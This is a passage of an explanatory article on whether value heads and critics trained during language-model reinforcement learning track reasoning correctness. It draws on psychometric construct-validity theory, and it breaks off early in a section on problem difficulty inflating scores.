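# Validating claims that a trained value head tracks reasoning correctness

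## What is a value head, and what is it trained to estimate?

A value head is a small output layer that turns a language model's internal state into a single number, an estimate of the reward that the text so far will eventually earn. Developers use value heads mostly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes many answers and the better-scoring ones become more likely. On a mathematics problem, the reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the head's output at each point estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. A value head can forecast right answers without the model representing whether its reasoning is correct, for example by using the difficulty of the problem. High estimates on good reasoning and low estimates on bad therefore suggest, but don't establish, that the model has such a representation. Whether a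 score measures what it is claimed to measure, which psychologists call construct validity, is a separate question from whether it forecasts well.

### Models, attempts and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token it processes, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model derives the next token's probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. Reasoning models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. An attempt is one complete trace and answer sampled for a problem, and a prefix is the problem plus an attempt up to some token. The model that writes the attempts is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token after any prefix. Because the policy samples from these probabilities, two attempts at the same problem can differ,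 and one may reach the correct answer while the other does not.

The reward comes from a verifier, which in mathematics is usually a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer and ignores the working. A critic is a network with a value head that developers train alongside the policy to predict this reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic's purpose as estimating the expected outcome at a given prefix, so that training can respond to the difference between the actual outcome and the expected one. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier or regression that a researcher fits afterwards to a model's hidden states without changing the model's weights.

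The usual measure of how well a score separates correct attempts from incorrect ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct attempt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four leaves it at 0.75, even though the halved scores are quite different as probabilities. How well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies is a separate property called calibration.

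### Attaching and fitting the head

The simplest value head is a list of weights, one for each entry in the hidden state. Each weight is multiplied by its matching entry, and the sum of the products is the score, which a sigmoid function can then map to the range from 0 to 1. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the typical critic as a copy of the language model with a scalar head of this kind. Training normally adjusts the weights of both the copy and the head. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that a single pass over a finished attempt yields a score at every token. A critic therefore produces a curve of scores, while a reward model for finished answers produces one number.

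Nobody has labelled what the score should be partway through an attempt. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard solution, which is to give every prefix the final reward as its target, with no discount for distance from the end. If a 2,000-token attempt ends right, all 2,000 prefixes get a 1, including those that contain a mistake the policy later fixed. If it ends wrong, they all get a 0, including any that contain no mistakes.

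This does not push the head towards the same score everywhere. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give the derivation. Hold one prefix s fixed and let the policy continue from it many times; some continuations earn R = 1 and others R = 0. If the head outputs v at this prefix, its average squared error is

E[(v − R)² | s],

whose derivative with respect to v is 2(v − E[R | s]). The error is therefore smallest when v equals the average reward, and since the reward is only ever 0 or 1, that average is a probability:

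V(s) = Pr(eventual success | s, policy).

If seven in ten continuations succeed, a head that outputs 1 has an average squared error of 0.30, one that outputs 0.5 has 0.25, and one that outputs 0.7 has 0.21, the lowest possible. Cross-entropy, the other common loss, is also lowest at 0.7.

Wang and colleagues also derive how the true value, V, changes from one token to the next. When V is expressed as odds, V/(1 − V), each new token multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability among continuations that will succeed to its probability among those that will fail. For example, if V is 0.5 and a certain token comes next in 20% of the continuations that succeed and 10% of those that fail, that token raises the odds from 1 to 2 and V to 0.67. The formula has no term for whether the token is true or follows from anything. A phrase such as "let me check that" therefore raises the value if it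 is more common in continuations that succeed, and a false statement lowers the value only to the extent that it is more common in continuations that fail.

All of this describes an ideal head. A long prefix hardly ever comes up twice in training, so a real head gets one outcome for it and has to generalise from other prefixes with similar hidden states. Any feature of those states that goes along with success will reduce its error. To find out how close a head comes, researchers use Monte Carlo continuations: they sample repeatedly from one prefix and take the success rate as an estimate of its true value. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) did this for 256 training problems, with one prefix from each and 16 continuations per prefix, and the critic's value was off by 0.211 on average. Sixteen samples are themselves a noisy yardstick, but the noise averages about 0.1 at most, which is too little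 to account for the gap. (Whether critics follow the rises and falls of value along an attempt is a further matter, on which early results are poor.)

Training can tolerate such errors. The update to the policy depends on the reward minus the predicted value, so a success changes the policy much less at a prefix with value 0.9 than at one with value 0.1. Venkatraman and colleagues note that, in the setting described here, a badly fitted value function makes this update noisier but leaves it correct on average. A policy may therefore improve even with a mediocre critic, so a good training curve is weak evidence about what the critic's score measures.

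### Five things that "correct" may mean

The probability of eventual success is a precise quantity, but people who say that a score tracks "correctness" may mean any of five things.

| Meaning | What it describes | How one would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Solvability | A problem, for a given policy | Sample many attempts and take the share with a right final answer |
| Eventual success | One attempt | Compare its final answer with the reference |
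| Step validity | One step, given the problem and the steps before it | Have an expert or a proof checker examine the step |
| Validity of the whole argument | One attempt | Examine whether the steps behind the answer establish it |
| The model's own confidence | The model, faced with an answer | Ask the model how probable it is that the answer is right |

Before an attempt begins, the prefix contains only the problem, and its value is the problem's solvability, which is the probability that the policy will solve it. Once the answer is written, the value is eventual success, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. In between, the target moves from solvability to eventual success. The validity of each step and of the whole argument affects the target only through its effect on the final answer. The model's confidence is not part of the target, though it may well correlate with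 it.

In practice, a trace has some of these properties without the others often enough to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 reasoning traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In 22 of them, the argument for the answer was still tenable. Eight of those errors were in an exploratory branch or were ones the model explicitly repaired before concluding, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. In the other two traces, the argument for the answer failed. In one of these, the question was whether a bridge mute raises or lowers a certain parameter in a model of the violin, and the language model got the direction right for a bad reason.

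The mismatch can also go the other way. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked 1,860 steps in 200 model solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. Over half of the steps by Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models tested, were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The benchmark accepts a solution only if every step passes. All 24 of the traces above would fail under that rule, so even "the whole argument is valid" needs a definition before anyone tests a score against it.

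### Why a perfect value head is not a step checker

Suppose a policy habitually rechecks its arithmetic. In one attempt, it writes that 17 × 6 = 112. The step is invalid, since the product is 102, but in nine out of ten continuations the policy notices the error and reaches the right answer, so the value just after the step is 0.9. In another attempt, the same policy correctly reduces a geometry problem to a single remaining case. This step is valid, but the remaining case is hard and only three in ten continuations solve it, so the value is 0.3. A perfect value head outputs exactly 0.9 and 0.3. Anyone who used it to check steps with a cutoff of 0.5 would accept the invalid step and reject the valid one.

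Changes in the value, like its level, can be a poor guide to whether a step is correct. The slip may have lowered the value only from 0.93 to 0.90, because this policy can easily repair it. The valid reduction may have lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, if the policy left an easier route by taking that step. Both changes accurately reflect the chance of success, even though the valid step produced the larger drop.

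Models do sometimes repair slips in practice. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took correct multi-step solutions, corrupted one step, cut the text off after it and had the model continue. Sometimes the model silently bypassed the error, sometimes it corrected it, and sometimes it carried the error through to a wrong answer. The error affected the outcome only in the last case. Some errors do lower the value. In one attempt that Wang and colleagues examined, the false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the success rate of the continuations by 0.992. Value and validity are clearly related, but how closely depends on how often the particular policy recovers from errors.

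Process reward models are designed to check individual steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise distinguishes them from value models: a process reward model evaluates the current step, while a value model estimates the prospects from there. The distinction blurs when developers label steps using Monte Carlo continuations, as they often do to save on human annotation. *SCAN* (2025) objects that a model trained on these labels estimates the completing model's potential to reach the answer rather than the correctness of the step. It describes a labelling rule that counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, our arithmetic slip would pass practically every time, and even an invalid step from which the policy recovers only one time in ten would pass in 57% of cases.

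### The same text, a different policy

The target is the success rate of a particular policy's continuations, so it changes when the policy does. Suppose that the policy recovers from the slip above two times in ten early in training and nine times in ten late in training. The text still contains the same error, 17 × 6 = 112, but the correct value has risen from 0.2 to 0.9. A head that was perfect for the early policy would now badly underestimate it. *Performance Foundations* makes this the main difference between reward models and critics in reinforcement learning: developers hold a reward model fixed so that the objective doesn't change, but they have to keep updating the critic as the policy changes.

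Models differ in how well they recover from errors. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) put an incorrect first step at the start of various open models' reasoning and let them continue. Accuracy fell by 3.7% to 11.4% for most of them, compared with the question alone, but Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large model from Alibaba, was unaffected. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model it tested recovered somewhat from inserted errors, but all except DeepSeek's R1 still performed meaningfully worse. If a policy always recovers, inserting an error would not change a perfect value head's score. A value head's score therefore needs to be checked against continuations from the policy it was fitted to, not from a stronger or weaker model, which may recover at a different rate.

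### From verifiers to "I know"

Scoring language-model reasoning token by token goes back at least to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and fine-tuned a model to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. They called this second model a verifier. It was a trained network with a value head, unlike today's answer-checking programs. The head was just a gain and a bias applied to the output for one reserved vocabulary item. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter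 model without one.

By default the verifier made a prediction after every token, which the paper likens to a "token-level value function". This version learned more slowly than one that scored only finished solutions, but ended up performing better. The team hypothesised that predicting throughout encouraged the model to attend to the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But small verifiers did well on the output of large generators, and the team suspected this was due to "relatively coarse heuristics". They also acknowledged that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and are therefore mislabelled as correct. In one of their hand-picked examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. They list this as a false negative but also say the verifier was correct to score it low. Both descriptions are fair, because the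 score was wrong as a prediction of the final answer's correctness but right as a judgment of the whole argument's validity.

Cobbe and colleagues also noted that the models of the time could not correct their own errors, so a solution that went wrong soon became unrecoverable. When a policy cannot recover from an error, the error sends the value towards zero, and a good value head comes close to being an error detector. Treating a value head as an error detector therefore made more sense in 2021 than it does for models that routinely go back and correct their mistakes.

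In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a value head to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the question alone, without seeing an attempted answer. They called the output P(IK), for "I know". For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They trained the whole model along with the head, and took the score at the last token of the question. P(IK) is an estimate of solvability, as the term is used above. They distinguished it from P(True), the probability a model assigns, when asked, to a particular answer being correct. Solvability is also not quite the same as knowledge. In a footnote, they give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model asked to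 name a composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked integers in that range at random.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 at separating held-out trivia questions it could mostly answer from those it could not. On GSM8K, a head trained only on trivia reached 0.624, and training on three more kinds of task raised that to 0.752. P(IK) also responded sensibly to context, rising from 18% to 78% for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question.

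Kadavath and colleagues saw that such a head might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, they trained P(IK) heads for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data, and compared scores on questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each head therefore carried some information specific to its model, but the difference was only about six percentage points, even on questions selected because the models differed on them. In a second experiment, they swapped the heads' training data between the models. Starting from the matching model helped predict B's successes but made no difference for A's.

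### A second network or a light readout

Critics were standard in early reinforcement learning of language models but later became less common. Storing and training them takes a lot of memory and compute, and according to Li and colleagues, many developers judged their estimates too unreliable to justify this. Replacement methods sample several attempts at each problem and use the average reward as the expected reward. This average directly estimates how solvable the problem is, and it is the same for every token of an attempt. Researchers have recently begun to bring critics back by improving or shrinking them.

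*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, May 2026) introduced POISE, a method that replaces a full-size critic with a linear regression on numbers the policy already computes. A full-size critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the regression has 5,123 inputs: an average hidden state from the end of the problem, another from the end of the reasoning trace, and three statistics of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. Choi and colleagues compared the regression with separately trained critics on 20 combinations of model and dataset, using the success rate over eight attempts at each held-out problem as the true value. The regression had a smaller average error in 16 of the 20 combinations and a higher correlation in 18. On one mathematics dataset with Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.870 for the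 regression and 0.676 for the critic.

The comparison slightly favored the readout. The critics received only the problem, while the readout also used an attempt at it, and 4,096 training examples are few for a network of several billion parameters. When Choi and colleagues did full policy training runs against a critic that did score every token, the margin was narrow, 50.1 to 49.3 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

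The score's meaning depends more on the readout's regression target, which for each attempt was the average reward of the *other* attempts at the same problem. Choi and colleagues say that the readout learns the value of the problem "rather than verifying its own reasoning". POISE relies on this. To keep the policy update unbiased, it computes the expectation for one attempt from the hidden states of a second, independent attempt, which makes sense only if the quantity being estimated is common to both. The readout therefore estimates how solvable the problem is, even though its input is the hidden states of a reasoning trace.

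The two designs also differ in what their accuracy shows about the policy's hidden states. A full-size critic is a second network with its own weights, and training may lead it to compute things the policy never does, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what those states contain. A linear readout can only compute a weighted sum of those states, so if it is accurate, they already contain the information in a simple form, though the policy might not use it.

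## What does it take to show that a score measures what its name says?

A school can check a spelling test against dictation, because everyone accepts that dictation shows how well a pupil spells. Anxiety and hostility have no such accepted measure. Psychologists call attributes like these constructs. They infer them from how people behave, and no single observation establishes how much of a construct a person has. Construct validation means gathering evidence that a test measures the construct it is named after. For a value head, the difficulty of validation depends on what the score is said to measure. A program can check eventual success from the final answer, but there is no equally simple check for whether the reasoning is correct.

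### A network of predictions

The founding account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which uses the example of an imaginary test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. If X measures anxiety, it should agree with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, whereas if it measures ambition, it should correlate with social class and career aims. In the imagined data, X correlates 0.45 with the friends' ratings and hardly at all with class or career aims, which fits anxiety better than ambition.

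Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that ties constructs to each other and to observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. "Correctness" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that a step is valid or that the policy will eventually succeed. A measure of step validity should fall sharply at a slip that the policy nearly always repairs, but a measure of eventual success should not.

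A failed prediction has three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the nomological network (the assumed relations between the construct and what we observe) is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Suppose a researcher inserts an error into a trace and the value head's score doesn't move. The head may not detect errors. The policy may recover from this error, in which case the assumption that it lowers the chance of success is false. Or the inserted text may not have been an error. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the network after a failure, but only if they test the revision on fresh data.

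Very close agreement with a related measure can also be a reason to doubt a score. A question that correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school children would be a suspicious item for an intelligence test, since bright younger children should sometimes beat older ones. A supposed measure of step validity that matched final answers perfectly would be suspicious for a similar reason, because traces with invalid steps often end in right answers. However, a test can become more reliable than the measure first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of warmth, and now they trust thermometers over that sense. A head trained on final answers could in principle track the correctness of reasoning better than its labels do, but showing this would take evidence beyond agreement with those labels.

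Cronbach and Meehl want researchers to estimate how much of a score reflects the construct, rather than pronounce the test valid. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that demands some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, which puts the relevant share between 36% and 84%. It would be misleading to count the variance a value head shares with problem difficulty as irrelevant in the same way, because policies make more mistakes on hard problems, so step validity is not independent of difficulty.

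Under the network view, validating a value head requires predictions made in advance, including some that would fail if the score reflected difficulty, length or confidence instead of correctness. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow this advice from Cronbach and Meehl, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Agreement between methods, difference between traits

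Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a standard procedure. They observe that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the scores. Variation due to the method is called method variance. One of their examples, a 1934 study, assessed schoolchildren's characters using classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.65 with their ratings of poise, but only 0.12 with honesty on the word test. The classmates' ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than honesty or poise.

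To detect this, one needs at least two traits and two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations between all the resulting scores, and Campbell and Fiske make four comparisons in it. With honesty and poise as the traits, they are:

1. Honesty by one method should correlate with honesty by the other, clearly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between honesty by one method and poise by the other.
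3. It should also be higher than the correlation between honesty and poise by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods produced the scores.

The first comparison provides convergent evidence, and the other three provide discriminant evidence. In the 1934 study, honesty fails the second comparison because one of its cross-method correlations with poise was 0.16, and it fails the third by a wide margin. Campbell and Fiske say that the second requirement looks too obvious to need stating, yet published tests frequently failed it.

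None of the comparisons requires different traits to be uncorrelated. In an assessment of clinical psychologists, staff and teammate ratings correlated 0.82 for talkativeness and 0.71 for assertiveness. Across the two groups of raters, neither trait correlated above 0.65 with any other trait. Talkative people tend to be assertive, so a high correlation between the two traits was expected, but the raters could still tell them apart. Comparing teammate ratings with self-ratings did not separate the two traits. Self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.48 with teammate-rated talkativeness, slightly more than self-ratings and teammate ratings of either trait correlated with each other.

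Random error pulls all correlations towards zero, which can make two measures of the same thing look distinct. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In a study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst as measured by an activity wheel correlated 0.87, with reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92. The corrected correlation is 0.87/√(0.83 × 0.92), or almost exactly 1, so the wheel did not distinguish hunger from thirst. Two measures count as distinct only if their corrected correlation is clearly below 1, but it can still be well above 0. Attempts at easy problems are more often correct, so over a mixed set of problems a score for the correctness of attempts should correlate with solvability, and a correlation of zero would count against the score.

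Psychologists disagree about how large method variance usually is. Campbell and Fiske estimate it by comparing same-method with cross-method correlations between different traits. These are 0.51 and 0.22 in their constructed example, and the gap is far wider for honesty and poise. Because studies differ this much, no standard discount for method variance can safely be applied to value heads, and it has to be estimated for the particular methods in use.

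What counts as method also depends on what one wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske discuss an old test of social intelligence whose three subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31 to 0.48 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness in the same formats, so it failed as a test of social intelligence. They then treated the formats (memory, comprehension and vocabulary) as the traits and social or abstract content as the method, and the same correlations showed some validity for comprehension and vocabulary. Similarly, someone measuring correctness would treat the length of a reasoning trace as a nuisance, while someone studying verbosity would treat it as the trait of interest.

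### Too much in a score, or too little

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two general ways a score can go wrong. It has construct-irrelevant variance if it reliably reflects something besides the construct, and construct underrepresentation if it leaves out part of the construct. A history exam written in difficult prose has construct-irrelevant variance, because poor readers get low marks even when they know the history. Messick calls this irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness raises scores instead, as when pupils taking a reading test already know the passage.

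A value head's score reflects irrelevant difficulty if it scores a sound argument lower because the problem resembles ones the policy usually fails. It reflects irrelevant easiness if it scores a wrong argument higher because the layout is tidy. The score underrepresents validity if it responds to arithmetic slips but not to a missing case in a proof, though the value head might still do well on a dataset where most errors are arithmetical.

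Messick concedes that people will argue about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematics looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power" as American teachers' standards define it. For value heads, what counts as irrelevant depends on what the scores are claimed to measure. Problem difficulty is irrelevant to whether a step is valid, but it belongs in an estimate of eventual success. The same scores can therefore be a sound estimate of eventual success but a contaminated measure of step validity. This fits Messick's view that validity is a property of the meaning people give to scores, not of the test itself.

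Messick treats validity as a single judgment with six aspects: content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential. The substantive aspect, which matters most here, concerns whether the process that produces the responses is the one the theory describes. For a value head, this requires examining how the network computes the score as well as what the score correlates with. The consequential aspect covers what happens when people use the scores, for instance when a developer rejects sound proofs because they scored low.

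### Does the attribute have to exist?

Scores can show the expected pattern of correlations even if the construct had no part in producing them. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) offer a simpler definition of validity that excludes such cases. Under their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

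Suppose a value head combines difficulty, length and hedging phrases in a way that produces every correlation anyone has thought to predict. On Cronbach and Meehl's view, the claim that it measures validity is well supported until a prediction fails, whereas on the causal view the claim was false all along. Cronbach and Meehl could reply that the more varied the successful predictions are, the less likely it is that a combination of such cues produced them all. That reply is reasonable for a handful of crude cues, but less reassuring for a network trained to find every cue that helps.

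The causal view also separates the claim that a head measures correctness from the stronger claim that the model represents it. Whether a written step is valid is a fact about the text, regardless of whether any model registers it. To show that a head measures validity, researchers must show that the score changes because the step has become invalid, and not merely because its wording has changed. The stronger claim also requires an internal state that varies with correctness and drives the score. Researchers can look for such a state by altering hidden states and observing how the score changes.

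Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts for tests of language models and prefers the nomological network. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and notes that research on models' internals has mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick's approach, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane later refined, avoids this problem, but Freiesleben thinks it offers too little help in defining the construct.

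Freiesleben's procedure has four steps. A researcher first lays out the network, borrowing from theories of human ability where possible, then builds a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence. Next, the researcher combines the tasks into capability scores and checks whether the capabilities correlate as the network predicts. For example, the network might predict that reasoning correlates with working memory and is independent of emotional intelligence. If the results don't match the predictions, the researcher revises either the benchmarks or the network, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. Freiesleben describes the discriminant check as a test that theoretically distinct capabilities are uncorrelated. This is stricter than anything in Campbell and Fiske, and it would be the wrong rule for correctness and solvability.

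The objection to the causal account has less force for value heads than for benchmarks of general reasoning, because "this step follows from the previous ones" is a much narrower attribute than "reasoning", and researchers can edit both the step and the hidden states that the head reads. Freiesleben also grants that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations. Correlations are therefore an easy first test that a genuine measure should pass, and experiments can then rule out false measures that also pass it.

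### Prefixes in place of people

Freiesleben's test-takers are whole models. A value head scores prefixes, so the psychologists' vocabulary needs a different translation.

| In psychology | For a value head | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A prefix | A problem and the first 300 tokens of an attempt |
| Trait | A property of the prefix | Validity of the latest step; chance of eventual success |
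| Method | A way of scoring that property | A trained head; Monte Carlo continuations; human annotation |
| Item | One scored observation within a method | One continuation, marked 1 or 0; one annotator's verdict |

The analogy with exams fits Monte Carlo continuations well, because the success rate is an average over continuations, just as an exam mark is an average over items. It fits the value head less well, because the head gives one number and has no items. A researcher could create items by rewording the prefix without changing its content. Prefixes, which take the place of test-takers, are also much less independent than people. Prefixes from one attempt overlap almost entirely, and attempts at one problem share its difficulty, so 100,000 prefixes drawn from 50 problems provide only 50 independent samples of problem difficulty. A prefix's chance of eventual success is defined only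 for a given policy, so the name of that trait needs to include the policy.

Deciding what counts as a second method is harder. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe and a small neural network to the same layer, both with final-answer labels, and their scores correlate at 0.95. If longer attempts failed more often in the training data, both will have learned to use length, and they will agree whether or not either has learned anything about correctness. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between maximally similar methods, to validity, which is agreement between maximally different ones. Agreement between the two probes is very near the reliability end. Moving one probe to another layer changes little, because each layer builds on the output of the one before. Training one on human judgments of individual steps helps more, because the labels then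 differ. A proof checker that never sees the hidden states is a fully separate method.

Measures can also be less independent than they seem. In the study of clinical psychologists, staff ratings agreed better with teammates' ratings than either did with self-ratings, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings. Annotators who know the final answer when they judge the steps have the same problem. A trained head and Monte Carlo continuations share a policy and an answer-checking program, so their agreement is good evidence about eventual success as that program defines it, but no evidence about step validity, which neither measures.

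Measuring confidence and validity with different methods can produce a false finding. Suppose a value head's score correlates 0.6 with a probe for the model's confidence and 0.3 with human judgments of validity. Shared method variance alone could explain the gap, because the head and the probe both read hidden states and the annotators don't. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the head mainly tracks confidence. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would also need a measure of confidence that doesn't use hidden states and a probe for validity that does.

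### Reliability, incremental validity and invariance

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that comes from real differences rather than random error. Refitting the value head with a different random seed or sample of training data and comparing the scores is a more useful check than running the same head twice on the same prefix, which normally gives the same number.

For Monte Carlo continuations, one can calculate it. If the true values V of a set of prefixes have variance σ², and each success rate comes from n continuations, then

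reliability = σ² / (σ² + average of V(1 − V)/n).

Suppose the true values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Estimates from one continuation per prefix then have a reliability of 0.36, and estimates from sixteen have 0.90. If all the prefixes come from one problem and their true values have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the reliability with sixteen continuations falls to 0.40. Even a perfect value head would then correlate with the estimates at just 0.63, the square root of 0.40. A low correlation within a problem may therefore be due to noise in the estimates rather than errors in the value head.

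Incremental validity is what a score adds to predictions that one could make without it. If a question-only baseline separates correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.80, and adding the head's score raises this to 0.81, the head has added little, even if its score predicts well alone. An increment shows that the score contains new information but does not identify that information, which could be the length of the attempt. The lack of an increment does not prove a score invalid, because two good measures of the same construct will be largely redundant.

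Measurement invariance means that a score has the same meaning in different groups. A weak form requires the score to reflect the same trait in each group. A stronger form requires a given change in the trait to change the score by the same amount, and the strongest also requires equal levels of the trait to receive equal scores on average. Suppose a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance of success in algebra but a 50% chance in geometry. Comparisons between algebra attempts may still be sound, but a geometry attempt is less likely to succeed than an algebra attempt with the same score of 0.7. The same problem can arise between two policies, or between short and long traces.

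### Right codes for the wrong reasons

Machine-learning researchers have applied these ideas mostly to benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks support their claims. In *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues sort nine existing metrics into a table of traits and methods. Their framework does not cover correctness of reasoning. They exclude logic, arithmetic and computer code because the framework assumes that small changes to a text make small changes to its meaning, and changing a plus to a minus can ruin a calculation.

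A closer parallel to value heads comes from social science, where researchers now use language models to sort texts into categories, or codes, such as "appeals to authority". They usually accept a model for this work if its codes agree with those of trained humans. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) argues that this agreement shows the coding is reliable but not that it is valid, because the model may reach the right code by relying on something that only correlates with what the code is meant to capture.

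Pita's evidence comes from earlier studies. In one, McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested them on pairs chosen so that the simple rule "yes if the sentences share most of their words" gave the wrong answer. Accuracy fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their ratings agreed with each other at 0.21 to 0.35 but correlated only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both ChatGPT and the humans took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Agreement with humans is therefore an unreliable test of a score if the humans use the same misleading cue, as could happen with annotators who are impressed by a fluent proof.

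Pita's remedy, called grain calibration, is meant to supply evidence for Messick's substantive aspect. The researcher breaks the construct into the parts its theory specifies and turns each into a yes-or-no question. For the moral category "care", the questions are whether the text refers to suffering, whether the welfare of a sentient being is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The model answers each question and quotes the words that justify its answer. An explicit rule, fitted to human codes, combines the answers, and the researcher checks whether the rule's weights make theoretical sense. For example, if nearly all the weight falls on the mention of suffering, the instrument is detecting vocabulary.

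Pita's paper presents no original data, and an obvious weakness of the proposal is that the same model answers the smaller questions and might take shortcuts there too. Pita accepts that a process can be open to inspection and still be wrong. A follow-up, *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), applies the method to AMALIA, a Portuguese language model. It cautions that the method does not establish that the scores predict anything or carry over to other populations. It also gives a practical answer to the objection that if an instrument is reliably right, the reason shouldn't matter. A model that codes every mention of a president as an appeal to authority will agree with humans as long as the texts are about judging presidents, but when it starts to disagree, nobody will know what to fix.

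A value head outputs a score without reasons, but a researcher can still break the construct into parts. "This step is valid" might become three questions: whether the step's calculation is right, whether the facts it uses were established earlier, and whether it covers every case. The researcher can then make a step fail on one of these at a time and check whether the score changes. A head that detected only wrong calculations might still match human graders on most school problems, where such errors are common, but it would be of little use on proofs.

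## Can a score look accurate merely by recognising hard problems?

Suppose a model solves one problem in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A score that gives every attempt its problem's solve rate, 0.9 or 0.1, ignores what the model wrote, yet its AUROC over all twenty attempts is 0.90. Within either problem, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts have the same score. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a coding agent, a language model that works on a task with software tools, solved one task from the Django web framework in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten.

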